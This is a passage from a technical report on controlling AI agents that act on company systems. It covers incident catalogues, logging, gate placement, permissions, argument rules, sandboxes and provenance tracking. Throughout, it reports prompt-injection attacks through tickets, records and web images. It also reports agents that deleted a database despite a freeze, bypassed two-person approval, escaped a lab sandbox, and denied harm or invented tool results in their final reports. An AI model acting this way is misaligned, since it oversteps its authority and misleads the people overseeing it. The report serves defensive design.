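Many of the infrastructure faults would prevent an agent from running. The largest category, software dependencies and installation, has 72 faults. The 47 faults in error handling are more worrying, because an agent may carry on after something has failed. In one database project, the software hid errors that occurred during a deletion. Checks inside the control layer can also have such faults. The agent framework AutoGen had a fault in the code for ending a run, so the agent kept going when it should have stopped.

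Faults like these hardly appear in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, partly because Wang, Alam and colleagues left out incidents caused by the vendor's own infrastructure. They also chose the cause closest to the agent's decision when a report gave several. If a software fault switched off an approval step and the agent then deleted a database, they would probably attribute the deletion to the agent's unchecked authority.

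Some faults begin before any of the four layers, in what a person asks for or hands over. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 public incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. Two researchers separately coded 139 of the incidents, and their agreement on the kinds of failure ranged from a kappa of 0.74 to 0.93. In 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the person understood they had delegated. For instance, a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs found it had bought a dozen for about $31. In another 81, people could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system.

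The study also describes authority that spreads beyond its original purpose. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China then went offline for about thirteen hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, according to press coverage that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite. Both accounts lead to much the same remedy, but the study places the first fault in delegation, while Amazon places it in the tool-access layer.

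These 695 incidents include many chatbots and voice assistants, and the person was involved at every step in 453 of the incidents, so the counts are a poor guide to how often an operations agent would fail in each way. The categories are still useful, because tracing a failure only as far as the core model would miss an instruction that was unclear from the start.

The Replit deletion falls into different categories under different rules. Wang, Zhu and colleagues list it as a failure of the user's control, because the agent ignored the freeze. The replication tested the shared database. Under the rule that Telukunta and colleagues used, the deletion would count as a control failure, since an account without access to the live database would have prevented it. These descriptions are compatible, but counts based on them measure different things, so a company couldn't meaningfully add them together.

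### What an organisation's own logs add

Public incident collections don't count uneventful use, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. For example, nobody knows how many deletions agents carried out correctly in the period that produced 72 harmful incidents. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the part of 2026 that it covers. The rise could mean that agents failed more often, that more people used them, or that journalists paid more attention.

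Publication is selective in other ways. Vendors with well-run disclosure programmes look worse than vendors that publish nothing, and dramatic failures attract more coverage than quiet ones. Companies seldom announce that a check worked. Kumar and colleagues found no information on how the controls performed for 390 of their 487 records, and the agent's tool access is listed as unknown in every record. A registry like this can help a company think of faults it had overlooked, but it can't show which check would have stopped most of them.

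A company can use its own logs to make the missing comparison with uneventful runs. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined 310 logged benchmark runs, across three models, of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. They labelled the runs using a list of 14 kinds of failure and compared successful runs with failed ones.

Repeating a step is on the list, but it also occurred in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2. An engineer who read only the failed runs might have blamed the repetition, although checking a measurement twice is often sensible. The strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, in which the agent declares success without adequate evidence. The article is inconsistent on this point, because it later lists incorrect verification among the flaws a run can recover from. Failure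 in these runs means a poor diagnosis, which is less serious than a damaged system.

Failed runs averaged 2.6 kinds of failure with the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, and 5.3 with the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B. In GPT-OSS-120B's runs, a small early mistake often led to the later ones. Counting every fault in a log would therefore exaggerate the importance of faults that tend to happen last, which is another reason to trace each harm to its first fault.

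To make such traces possible, the operations company should log the model's version, its standing instructions, the tool results it read before acting, the verdict of every check, and the state of the affected system before and after the action. The agent's own account can't replace these logs, because in the replications, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

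Logs are least useful for assessing rare disasters. Suppose the agent restarts the payment server 50 times a month and nothing goes wrong for a year. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, an event that hasn't occurred in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 600 safe restarts, the rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about 1 in 200, or three a year. The company should therefore keep on its list any fault that has happened elsewhere and could happen on its own systems, even if its logs contain no example.

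### Weighting the faults and filling in the table

A simple count treats all incidents alike. The ROGUE-AI catalogue has one entry for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, and one for a deleted folder of family photographs. To decide which faults matter most, a company has to include severity (how much each event would cost) and exposure (how often the agent is in a position to cause it):

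expected monthly loss = exposures per month × share of exposures that would end in harm × cost of each harm.

The exposure count for each fault should include only the actions that could trigger it. Most of the operations agent's 20,000 monthly tool calls delete nothing, so that total is the wrong figure for a deletion fault. The cost should include lost business as well as repairs. A fault that could bankrupt the company in one event needs attention however small its expected loss, because the company wouldn't survive long enough for its losses to average out.

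The left-hand column of the table below is a blank form that a company can copy. The other columns fill it in for three faults of the operations agent, which together account for 4.5 of the agent's ten harmful calls a month. All the figures are invented and are for an agent with no checks in place.

| What to record | Lost orders | Wiped live database | Leaked customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Clearing old sessions also deletes the orders linked to them | A software test empties tables in the live database | The agent sends customer records to a stranger, following an instruction planted in a ticket |
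| First fault | Nobody told the agent about the database's deletion rule | An engineer lent the agent an administrator's account for one job and never withdrew it | The ticket's text entered the prompt with no mark that it was untrusted |
| Where it began | Execution environment | The request, before any layer | Control layer |
| Checks that could have stopped it | A count of affected orders; an account that cannot delete; a person's approval | A separate account for tests; an expiry date on borrowed access; a live database that refuses connections from test machines | Removal of untrusted text; a model judge that reads outgoing messages; a network rule that allows only listed destinations |
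| Easiest place to stop it | Tool-access layer (count of orders) | Tool-access layer (separate account) | Execution environment (network rule) |
| Exposures per month | 50 bulk deletions | 300 test runs | 500 tickets with text from outside |
| Share that would end in harm | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harmful events per month | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Cost of each | $20,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected monthly loss | $20,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
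| Basis for the share | Replay of past deletions on a copy of the database | Logs of test runs | Guess |

None of the three faults began in the tool-access layer, but two of them are easiest to stop there. Ranking the events by expected loss instead of frequency reverses their order. The wiped database is the most frequent event but has the smallest expected loss, while the leak is the rarest and has the largest.

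However, the leak's top ranking depends on a guess. If only 1 in 5,000 tickets led to a leak, the expected loss would fall to $6,000 a month and the leak would rank last. The company can improve the estimate by planting harmless instructions in test tickets and counting how often the agent follows them. Until then, it should enter a range of $6,000 to $30,000 in the table.

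## Choosing the points that every action must pass

A gate on the operations agent's database tool could stop the loss of the orders. It would do nothing when a software test empties the live database, because the tests make their own connection. In the company's table, these two faults cause four harmful events a month, one through the tool and three through the tests. If u is the share of harmful actions that take a route around the gate, and m is the gate's miss rate on the rest, then

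overall miss rate = u + (1 − u)m.

With u at 75% and m at 10%, the gate misses 77.5% of these events. Reducing m to 1% only lowers that figure to about 75%, while moving the original gate to the database, where both routes end, lowers it to 10%. The company should therefore decide where to put a gate before spending money to improve it.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers faced this problem when people began to share computers. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to work on one machine, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered how to protect it from a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what that user may do.

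Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If it failed the third requirement, nobody could know whether it met the first two. He also concluded that any program the mechanism exempts becomes part of the security system and must meet the same requirements.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called the operating system to read or write files, and the operating system mostly ran with that limit switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and test attacks had repeatedly broken into it. An agent's control layer has a similar gap if it checks the text of a shell command and then lets the resulting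 program run unrestricted.

Anderson thought a database query system could be made secure even on existing machines, provided that trusted people built it, every query went through the monitor, and users couldn't write programs. By the same reasoning, an agent that can only choose from a fixed set of queries is much easier to control than the operations agent, which writes and runs code. The size requirement also rules out a model judge as the reference monitor, because nobody can test a language model completely. The concept depends on correctly identifying who is making each request, so an agent using a borrowed administrator's account would pass as the administrator.

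Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the first requirement into the principle of complete mediation, which says that the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks. Reusing a refusal does little harm, but an earlier approval may no longer be justified if conditions have changed, for instance if someone has since pointed a test account at the live database.

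Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused. It also comes before any decision about gates, because a route that the job doesn't require can be removed instead of gated.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. An action mistakenly left off a list of prohibitions gets through, possibly without anyone noticing.

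### What a gate at the database cannot know

A gate that every command must pass can still lack the information it needs. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explain why in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of copying a file between two computers. The network can check each packet of data for errors, but the file might also be damaged on a disk, in memory or by a bug in the copying program. The only check that covers all of these is to read the finished copy back from the second computer's disk and compare its checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) with the original's. Checks along the way can make retries less frequent, but they can't replace the final comparison.

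According to the end-to-end argument, only the application at the endpoints has enough information to tell whether some functions have been carried out correctly, so a check lower down is partial. One network at MIT checked data on each hop between gateway computers but not while the data was inside a gateway. Programmers assumed that these checks made transfers reliable. Then one gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million, which corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

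A gateway in front of the company's database is in much the same position. When it receives the command to delete the old session records, it can check that the command is valid and detect that 4,000 orders would be deleted, but it can't check whether anyone wants that result. If the ticket had asked to remove a closed test shop, deleting 4,000 orders would have been correct. The endpoint here is the person who filed the ticket, or whoever is responsible for the orders.

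The database's report that a command succeeded is also weak evidence that the task succeeded. Saltzer and colleagues make this point about delivery receipts, which show that a message arrived but not that the receiving program acted on it. To confirm that the ticket is resolved, somebody has to check that the website is faster and the orders are still there.

The argument applies only partly to agents. The file-copying program can wait until the end to check because the original is still on the first computer, so it can try again if the copy is bad. A deletion leaves no original unless there is a backup, so the check must happen before the result becomes permanent. This is possible with a database transaction but not with an email.

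A low-level gate can also enforce some rules without knowing an action's purpose. Saltzer and colleagues accept encryption of all network traffic as an extra firewall against programs that leak data, even though applications still need their own encryption. Similarly, a database can prevent an account from ever deleting a table, regardless of the ticket's contents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends fixed controls of this kind wherever a safety property can be expressed outside the model. In its example, the model may propose a database query, but a validator and a policy engine decide whether it runs.

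In the remaining cases, the gate needs some information about the action's purpose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want systems to record who authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it, so that an attacker's text can't trigger actions under the user's authority. The operations company could have the gate fetch the ticket directly from the ticket system. If the agent supplied a summary instead, the gate would be relying on the component it is meant to check.

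### A simple controller over a complex one

The Simplex architecture lets aircraft engineers use a complex controller that they can't fully verify. That controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-understood one is ready to take over. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, while a small verified component prevents it from adding, removing or altering items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program does the sorting, so the output is always correct no matter how faulty the fast program is.

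In flight, a monitor often can't determine whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the aircraft would still be within the range of conditions from which the simple controller can keep it stable, which is easier. The monitor rejects any command that might lead outside that range and allows the others without confirming that they are right. Boeing had decided against separately developed versions of the 777's software, but it did use two controllers of this kind. The normal one was new and sophisticated, and the secondary one used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years.

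Unlike N-version programming, this approach allows the backup to be less capable than the main program, as long as it is simple, safe from the main program's faults, and quick enough to act in time. Later work on checking systems as they run, often called runtime assurance, builds on similar ideas. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes robot controllers that alter an unsafe command just enough to make it safe, and a planned "minimal risk condition" that the robot enters when no safe command is available.

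Simplex needs a safe state that a program can check and a safe fallback. A software agent often has neither. Physics gives the limits within which an aircraft is stable, but there is no equation for whether a company's records are in good order. The company can check particular conditions, such as the number of orders or whether the shop responds, but only those that someone thought of.

The fallback is usually harder to find, since no simple program can take over a half-finished ticket. Most control layers can only stop the agent, which isn't always safe. An agent interrupted while moving orders from one database table to another might leave some in neither.

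Some tasks have both a checkable result and a safe fallback, and the company can arrange for more tasks to have them. For a deletion inside a transaction, the result to check is the order count, and the fallback is cancelling the transaction. A new version of the website can have both if the company keeps the old version ready. The only fallback for an email to a customer is not to send it, so the gate has to decide beforehand.

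### Listing the effect paths

An effect path is any route by which an agent's output can change something outside the agent. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* defines the security boundary by the effect paths that the agent can't bypass, and it treats any route around the controls as a design defect. NVIDIA is promoting its own runtime, OpenShell, for this purpose, but the test applies equally well to other products. A safety tool that the agent can choose not to call, for example, fails the test.

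A company can find its gate positions in five steps:

1. List every credential the agent can use, every network address it can reach and every place it can write.
2. For each of those places, find out which people and programs act on what the agent writes there, and what they can change in turn. Continue until each path reaches something worth protecting or comes to an end.
3. Remove the paths that the agent's job doesn't require.
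4. Mark where the remaining paths meet, and put a gate at the last shared point before the harm.
5. Find out who or what can change the gate, and move it if the answer includes the agent.

People are most likely to skip the second step. A list of the agent's tools looks complete even though it omits the programs that later run the agent's code or send its text, as well as shared services such as message queues and package stores. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that any mechanism shared between users could carry information between them. NVIDIA mentions agents that in 2026 found an unexpected way out of a laboratory environment to the open internet.

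For the operations agent, the list might look like this:

| Effect path | What it can change | Where to act |
|---|---|---|
| Database tool | Live database | Gate at the database |
| Software tests that the agent runs | Live database, through the borrowed administrator's account | Withdraw the account; gate at the database |
| Code edits that the deployment system installs | Live database and website, through the shop's own account | Gate at the deployment system |
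| Replies that the ticket system emails to customers | What outsiders learn | Gate on outgoing replies |
| Direct connections to the internet | What outsiders learn | Gate at the network exit |
| Restart commands | Payment server | Gate at the service that restarts servers |
| Files in a shared folder from which a nightly script runs commands | Anything the script's account can change | Remove the agent's access to the folder |

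The list corrects the company's earlier plan, which expected a network rule to be the easiest way to stop the leak of customer data. The rule has to allow connections to the ticket system because the agent needs them to work. A stranger could therefore plant an instruction in a ticket and receive customer records in the reply, which the ticket system sends from its own server. The network rule is still useful against direct uploads, but outgoing replies need a separate gate.

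The list also shows that a database gate that examines only the agent's account would miss code the agent wrote, because that code reaches the live database under the shop's account. The company could apply the order count to bulk deletions by every account. It would still need a gate at the deployment system, because faulty code can do harm without deleting anything in bulk.

Saltzer and Schroeder's questions are useful for the last step. To find out whether a person can open a file, they ask whether that person has access, then whether the person can change who has access, then whether the person can change who may change it, and so on. An agent that can't edit the gate's rules can still change the gate indirectly if the deployment system installs the gate from the repository where the agent edits code.

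To look for missing paths, the company can copy its systems, set every gate in the copy to refuse everything, and see whether the agent can still change a test record. If it can, the list omitted a path, but if it can't, the list may still be incomplete. Anderson said much the same about teams hired to break into computers, whose failure leaves the security of the system unknown.

### One strong gate or several layers

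NVIDIA argues that final authority belongs in the infrastructure beneath the agent. The control layer can guide the agent, but programmers design it to be easy to modify, so it is a poor place for a guarantee. Rules scattered across prompts, control layer and infrastructure also make it hard to tell which version applies. These are good reasons for a strong gate at the tool boundary, although NVIDIA doesn't claim that the gate is enough. It concedes that the policy can be wrong, and it also asks for independent checks and human approval for work on production systems.

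Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer is enough, however well designed, because the necessary facts become available at different times. They imagine a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms. The instruction and the home's policies determine whether it may enter them during rest periods. It can learn only from its sensors that a medical procedure has closed one of the rooms, and it can detect a resident stepping into the corridor only while it is moving. A check on the plan happens before the later facts are available, but waiting to check until the robot is moving would let an unauthorised plan start.

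The lost orders support part of this argument, since a check that reads only the ticket and the command can't detect them. But the proof establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Bensalem and colleagues count stages of checking, so they treat a single component that checks at all three stages as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. By that definition, a database gate that reads the ticket, counts the orders and monitors the transaction until it commits has three layers, even though it is one program in one place. They object that hidden stages are harder to audit and measure, which is a sensible reason to separate them but doesn't show that a single gate can't work.

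The proof also assumes that someone can decide whether a plan is authorised before observing the world. Whether deleting the session records is authorised depends on the world, because the person who filed the ticket wants them deleted only if no orders are deleted with them. An agent that revises its plan after every tool result also has no single point before observation at which to decide this. The stage that deals with movement fits a robot better than a database command, although a data transfer that runs for hours has a similar stage.

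The evidence from benchmarks is indirect. None of 16 agents scored above 60% on AgentSafetyBench, a set of safety tests, and they did worse on behaviour (30.4%) than on content (68.4%). Bensalem and colleagues say such results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it. Weak guardrails could produce the same scores, and the paper doesn't compare the same agent under one layer and under three. It also cites AgentSpec, which prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of code-agent cases using runtime rules that the paper assigns to a single layer.

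In the paper's robot example, three layers do their jobs with illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Each layer guards against a different danger, so they form a series system, and the robot is safe only if all three work. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.79. In parallel, with every layer able to catch the same danger, the probability of safety would be 0.9996. A company that adds a layer for a new kind of harm gets wider coverage, but it shouldn't multiply miss rates as if it had added a second check for the old harm.

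One of the paper's formulas is presented as a lower bound on the probability that the robot is safe, but it is actually an upper bound. It adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together and includes no further terms. The formula gives 0.830, while the exact value for the same inputs is 0.826. It needs correcting before use, because treating its result as a guarantee would overstate safety.

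The two positions are compatible if the company separates the authority to allow an action from the information used to judge it. The gates where paths meet would have final authority, and they could use the ticket, the database and any warning from the control layer. NVIDIA suggests that risk signals should only reduce what an agent may do. A model judge could then stop the deletion early, but if it approved the command, the gate would still check the order count. If the count was 4,000, the gate would hold the deletion until someone who knew what the orders were for decided whether to allow it.

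## Checks on tool access: permissions, rules and limits

After deciding where to place its checks, a company has to decide what they should block. It should first ask whether the agent needs each tool, then how little access that tool needs. Next, it should set rules on arguments, limit amounts and rates, and provide ways to preview or undo actions. Running the agent's programs in a sandbox then limits the harm from anything these controls miss.

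### Withholding tools and narrowing credentials

An agent that has no way to restart the payment server can't restart it by mistake, even if the model proposes it. Telling the agent not to use a powerful tool is a much weaker safeguard. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, on which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure. An agent whose ordinary database connection times out might therefore use an administrator's tool if it has one.

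Withholding a tool prevents the agent from doing any task that needs it. *Progent* (2025) illustrates this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. A defence that withheld whole tools either blocked a tool that the task needed or left that tool fully open to the attacker. The Progent system, which also checks the arguments of each call, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before.

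Withholding a tool also fails if the agent has another that does the same job. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that runs on a separate machine and approves or refuses tool calls. When two agent programs kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Removing the operations agent's database tool would achieve little if the agent could start a database client from a shell.

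If the agent does need the tool, the company can limit the tool's credential to a specific task, resource and period. For example, a credential for the company's software tests would give access only to the test database and expire when the job ends. Kodathala's gateway keeps credentials away from the agent altogether and supplies one only after approving a call.

Narrow credentials interrupt legitimate work when a task needs access that nobody foresaw. If this happens often, an engineer may let the agent use an account with broader permissions to finish the job.

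There may also be no single narrowest credential for a task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For 30 to 33% of the tasks built from Microsoft's table, and 3.2% of those built from Google's own groupings, there were at least two minimal sets of permissions, each allowing something that the other didn't. To read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent could use a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which write data, or a read-only one that covers 565. A company that mainly fears damage should choose the read-only permission, while one that mainly fears leaks might prefer the other. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face this choice.

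Permissions with the same privilege rating can differ widely in what they allow. For one of the tasks, either of two permissions that Microsoft rates the same would be enough, but one allows 355 operations and the other 11. Letting a model choose isn't reliable either. In 22.1% of 1,708 choices by six frontier models, another option matched or beat the model's choice on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

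Even a well-chosen credential may not limit an action's side effects. In the operations company's database, deleting sessions triggers an automatic deletion of orders, which the database carries out under its own authority. An account allowed to delete sessions but not orders would therefore still cause the orders to be deleted.

### Rules about arguments

A rule about arguments checks the details of a tool call, such as who will receive a payment, and can stop harm that those details reveal. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but also blocked one legitimate payment because it was the first to that recipient.

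Someone has to turn the company's written policy into rules, and mistakes are common at this step. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to draft rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. One clause required the user to be authenticated before any action. The drafted rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no user could log in. Another drafted rule would have required the user's confirmation before eight read-only operations, such as checking a flight's status. A program that compared the drafts with the tools' definitions repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for faults like these.

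With the surviving rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke company policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero in 288 attempts. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%.

One of the banking rules blocks some legitimate payments and allows some that an attacker requested. It allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or the account has paid before. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the recipient's account number appears only in the file, so the rule refuses the payment. In 8 of the 288 attempts, the agent diverted the attacker's requested payment to someone the account had paid before, and the rule allowed it.

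Writing new rules for each request doesn't solve this. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent's automatic version on the same tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Most of the successful attacks exploited requests to pay a bill. The request didn't name a recipient, so Progent had nothing to compare the attacker's account number with. (Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and there were only 16 ordinary tasks.)

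They also replayed rules over recorded conversations from an agent with no gate, and found one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in conversations that had ended successfully. The operations company could replay each new rule over last month's 20,000 calls before switching it on, to see how much harmless work the rule would stop. This wouldn't reveal which rules are missing.

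### Limits on amounts and rates

A limit reduces the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted in detail. If the agent can refund at most $500 a day, a new kind of refund error costs at most $500 a day until someone notices it. But the limit also delays legitimate large jobs.

A limit on each command doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm through several smaller commands. If each command can delete at most 10,000 rows, an agent could still delete 45,000 rows in five commands. It might do this without trying to evade the limit, since programmers routinely split large jobs into batches. The company should therefore also limit the daily total, and count it per account so that starting a new session doesn't reset it.

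Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, tested fixed limits on commands to physical equipment. APEXA is an agent system at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays) in Illinois. It mainly processes X-ray data, but it can also move the motors that position equipment. Before any motor command goes out, code on the motor-control server makes five checks:

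- whether the target position is within the permitted range
- whether the motor has reached a limit switch
- whether the move covers more than half of the motor's travel
- whether the speed is within bounds
- whether a continuous movement would last too long

The researchers gave 50 dangerous scenarios to each of four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), for a total of 200 trials on a simulated motor controller. No unsafe command got through when the five checks enforced the limits in code, but 15 did when the safety rules were only in the model's prompt. Nine of these were excessively large moves and four were out of range. Every model had at least one failure.

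The zero doesn't show that the five rules cover every hazard. Tripathi and colleagues say it holds "by construction", since code that blocks positions beyond a limit will block them whichever model sends them. Testing more models would add little evidence. As they describe the five checks, none compares the positions of two motors, so two moves that are each within limits might still cause a collision. A limit could also become wrong when someone mounts a larger detector.

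The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Every scenario called for a refusal, so a gate that refused all commands would also have scored zero out of 200. At a real instrument, some necessary moves may cover more than half of a motor's travel.

### Previews, undo and repeated actions

A preview shows what an action would do before it takes effect, while a reversible action lets someone restore the earlier state. These controls can catch harm that isn't visible in the arguments, such as the lost orders. An email tool can save drafts instead of sending them, and a database can copy rows to a holding table before deleting them. The copy has to include the linked orders as well as the sessions, or restoring it won't undo the damage.

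Previews and undo both take time and storage, and a database transaction that stays open for review can make other users wait. A preview is unreliable if the data change before the action runs, so the company should commit the same transaction in which it counted the rows. Undoing an action is less useful once other people or programs have relied on the result. It can also come too late, since restoring an order after three days doesn't help a customer who needed the parcel sooner.

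An agent may also not know whether its action happened. In a non-atomic failure, an action takes full or partial effect but the reply doesn't reflect this. For example, the agent asks a billing service to credit a customer $20. The service does so, but the network loses the reply. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer receives $40. Deleting old sessions twice would be harmless, because the rows would already be gone.

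*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes three related problems: a change may take time to become visible, a job may be only partly complete, or another program may have altered the data in the meantime. The paper proposes that, after an unclear reply, software around the tool should read the affected system and repeat the action only if the intended result is missing. The software also attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

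The experiment used 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, covering two tasks (activating a customer's account and recording an invoice) at three fault levels. Each combination of task and fault level had 25 runs with verification and 25 with plain retries. At the highest level, calls had a 35% chance of timing out after the request was sent, and smaller chances of the other three problems.

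With plain retries, the share of runs that duplicated an action rose between the lowest and highest fault levels from 20% to 72% in the customer task and from 32% to 76% in the invoice task. With verification, it rose from 0% to 20% in both tasks. At the highest fault level, verification also raised task success from 64% to 100% in the customer task and from 96% to 100% in the invoice task.

The paper calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but its table gives p-values slightly above 0.05 for the customer task at the two lower fault levels. The comparison also made a reduction more likely, because the prompt for plain retries told the agent not to check first and not to use idempotency keys.

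In a separate test of the customer task at the middle fault level, checking seemed to matter more than retrying. Plain retries succeeded in about 58% of runs and caused duplicates in 42%. When the agent verified before retrying, the figures were 72% and 28%. When it verified and never retried, they were 80% and 20%. Mansoor and colleagues regard the results of the two verification methods as comparable.

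If verification reads out-of-date data, it may miss that an action has already succeeded and repeat it. Someone also has to define success for each action. For example, a check that only confirms an invoice exists would pass an invoice with no amount.

In APEXA, a network gateway sometimes dropped a tool call without reporting it, and models then described analyses that had never run, including file sizes. APEXA now withholds the model's answer if the model requested a tool but none ran in that turn.

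### Confining programs and network access

A program that the agent writes can do things that don't appear in any tool call. A sandbox limits what the program can reach, such as particular files or machines, without anyone having to predict its commands. If the operations company ran its tests in a sandbox with no route to the live database, the tests couldn't empty its tables even with the administrator's account.

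Ordinary work often requires access outside the sandbox. Building software, for example, usually means downloading packages, and each exception to the sandbox's rules opens a path that an agent could misuse. A network rule that permits a website usually permits everything the agent can do there, so a company that allows a code-hosting site for downloads may also be allowing uploads of customer data. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that lists of approved operations on a site could distinguish actions that restrictions on whole sites could not.

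A sandbox also can't limit what an agent does elsewhere with the credentials it holds. If the agent has a key to the company's cloud account and a permitted connection to the cloud provider, it can delete servers without leaving the sandbox.

### Tracking where data came from

Another approach is to record where each piece of data came from and restrict which tools it can influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, does this with two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, and returns values to the program, but it can't call tools. The software that runs the program also tracks the source of each value, so it can enforce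 policies such as never emailing private data to someone not allowed to read it.

The guarantee is that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan. This is stronger protection than a filter or a model judge gives, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

The drawback is that the planning model must write the whole program before seeing any results. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL's headline result was 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% without it, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in task completion again with five models in AssetOpsBench, an industrial benchmark in which one agent delegates work to others. It averaged 21.6 points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred because the need for another step became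 clear only after a tool returned its result.

They also found that the guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to a group. In their demonstration, a database agent, a coordinating agent and a messaging agent each used CaMeL. A database record contained an instruction to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, but the coordinator then pasted a summary of the records into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

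The solution was to pass untrusted values between agents separately from the instructions. In 949 attack trials per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channel. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL made it complete fewer tasks without adding protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

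*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a later system that lets the planning model read untrusted text if it needs to. Prudentia builds on FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system. Each value has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted, and anything derived from two documents is readable only by people who may read both.

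In Prudentia, once the planning model has read untrusted text, its later consequential actions generally need a person's approval. The model can instead ask the person to endorse the text itself, so an email with ten requests might need one approval rather than ten. Prudentia tells the model about these rules so that it can take them into account when planning. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

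Kolluri and colleagues exclude ordinary model mistakes, malicious users and tools with poisoned descriptions from these guarantees. The guarantees would not prevent the loss of the orders, because the employee who filed the ticket is trusted and nobody is attacking the company.

Untrusted data can also influence which of its planned steps an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. A misleading image on a web page could make the agent take a harmful path that its plan already allowed. The paper's version of CaMeL retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

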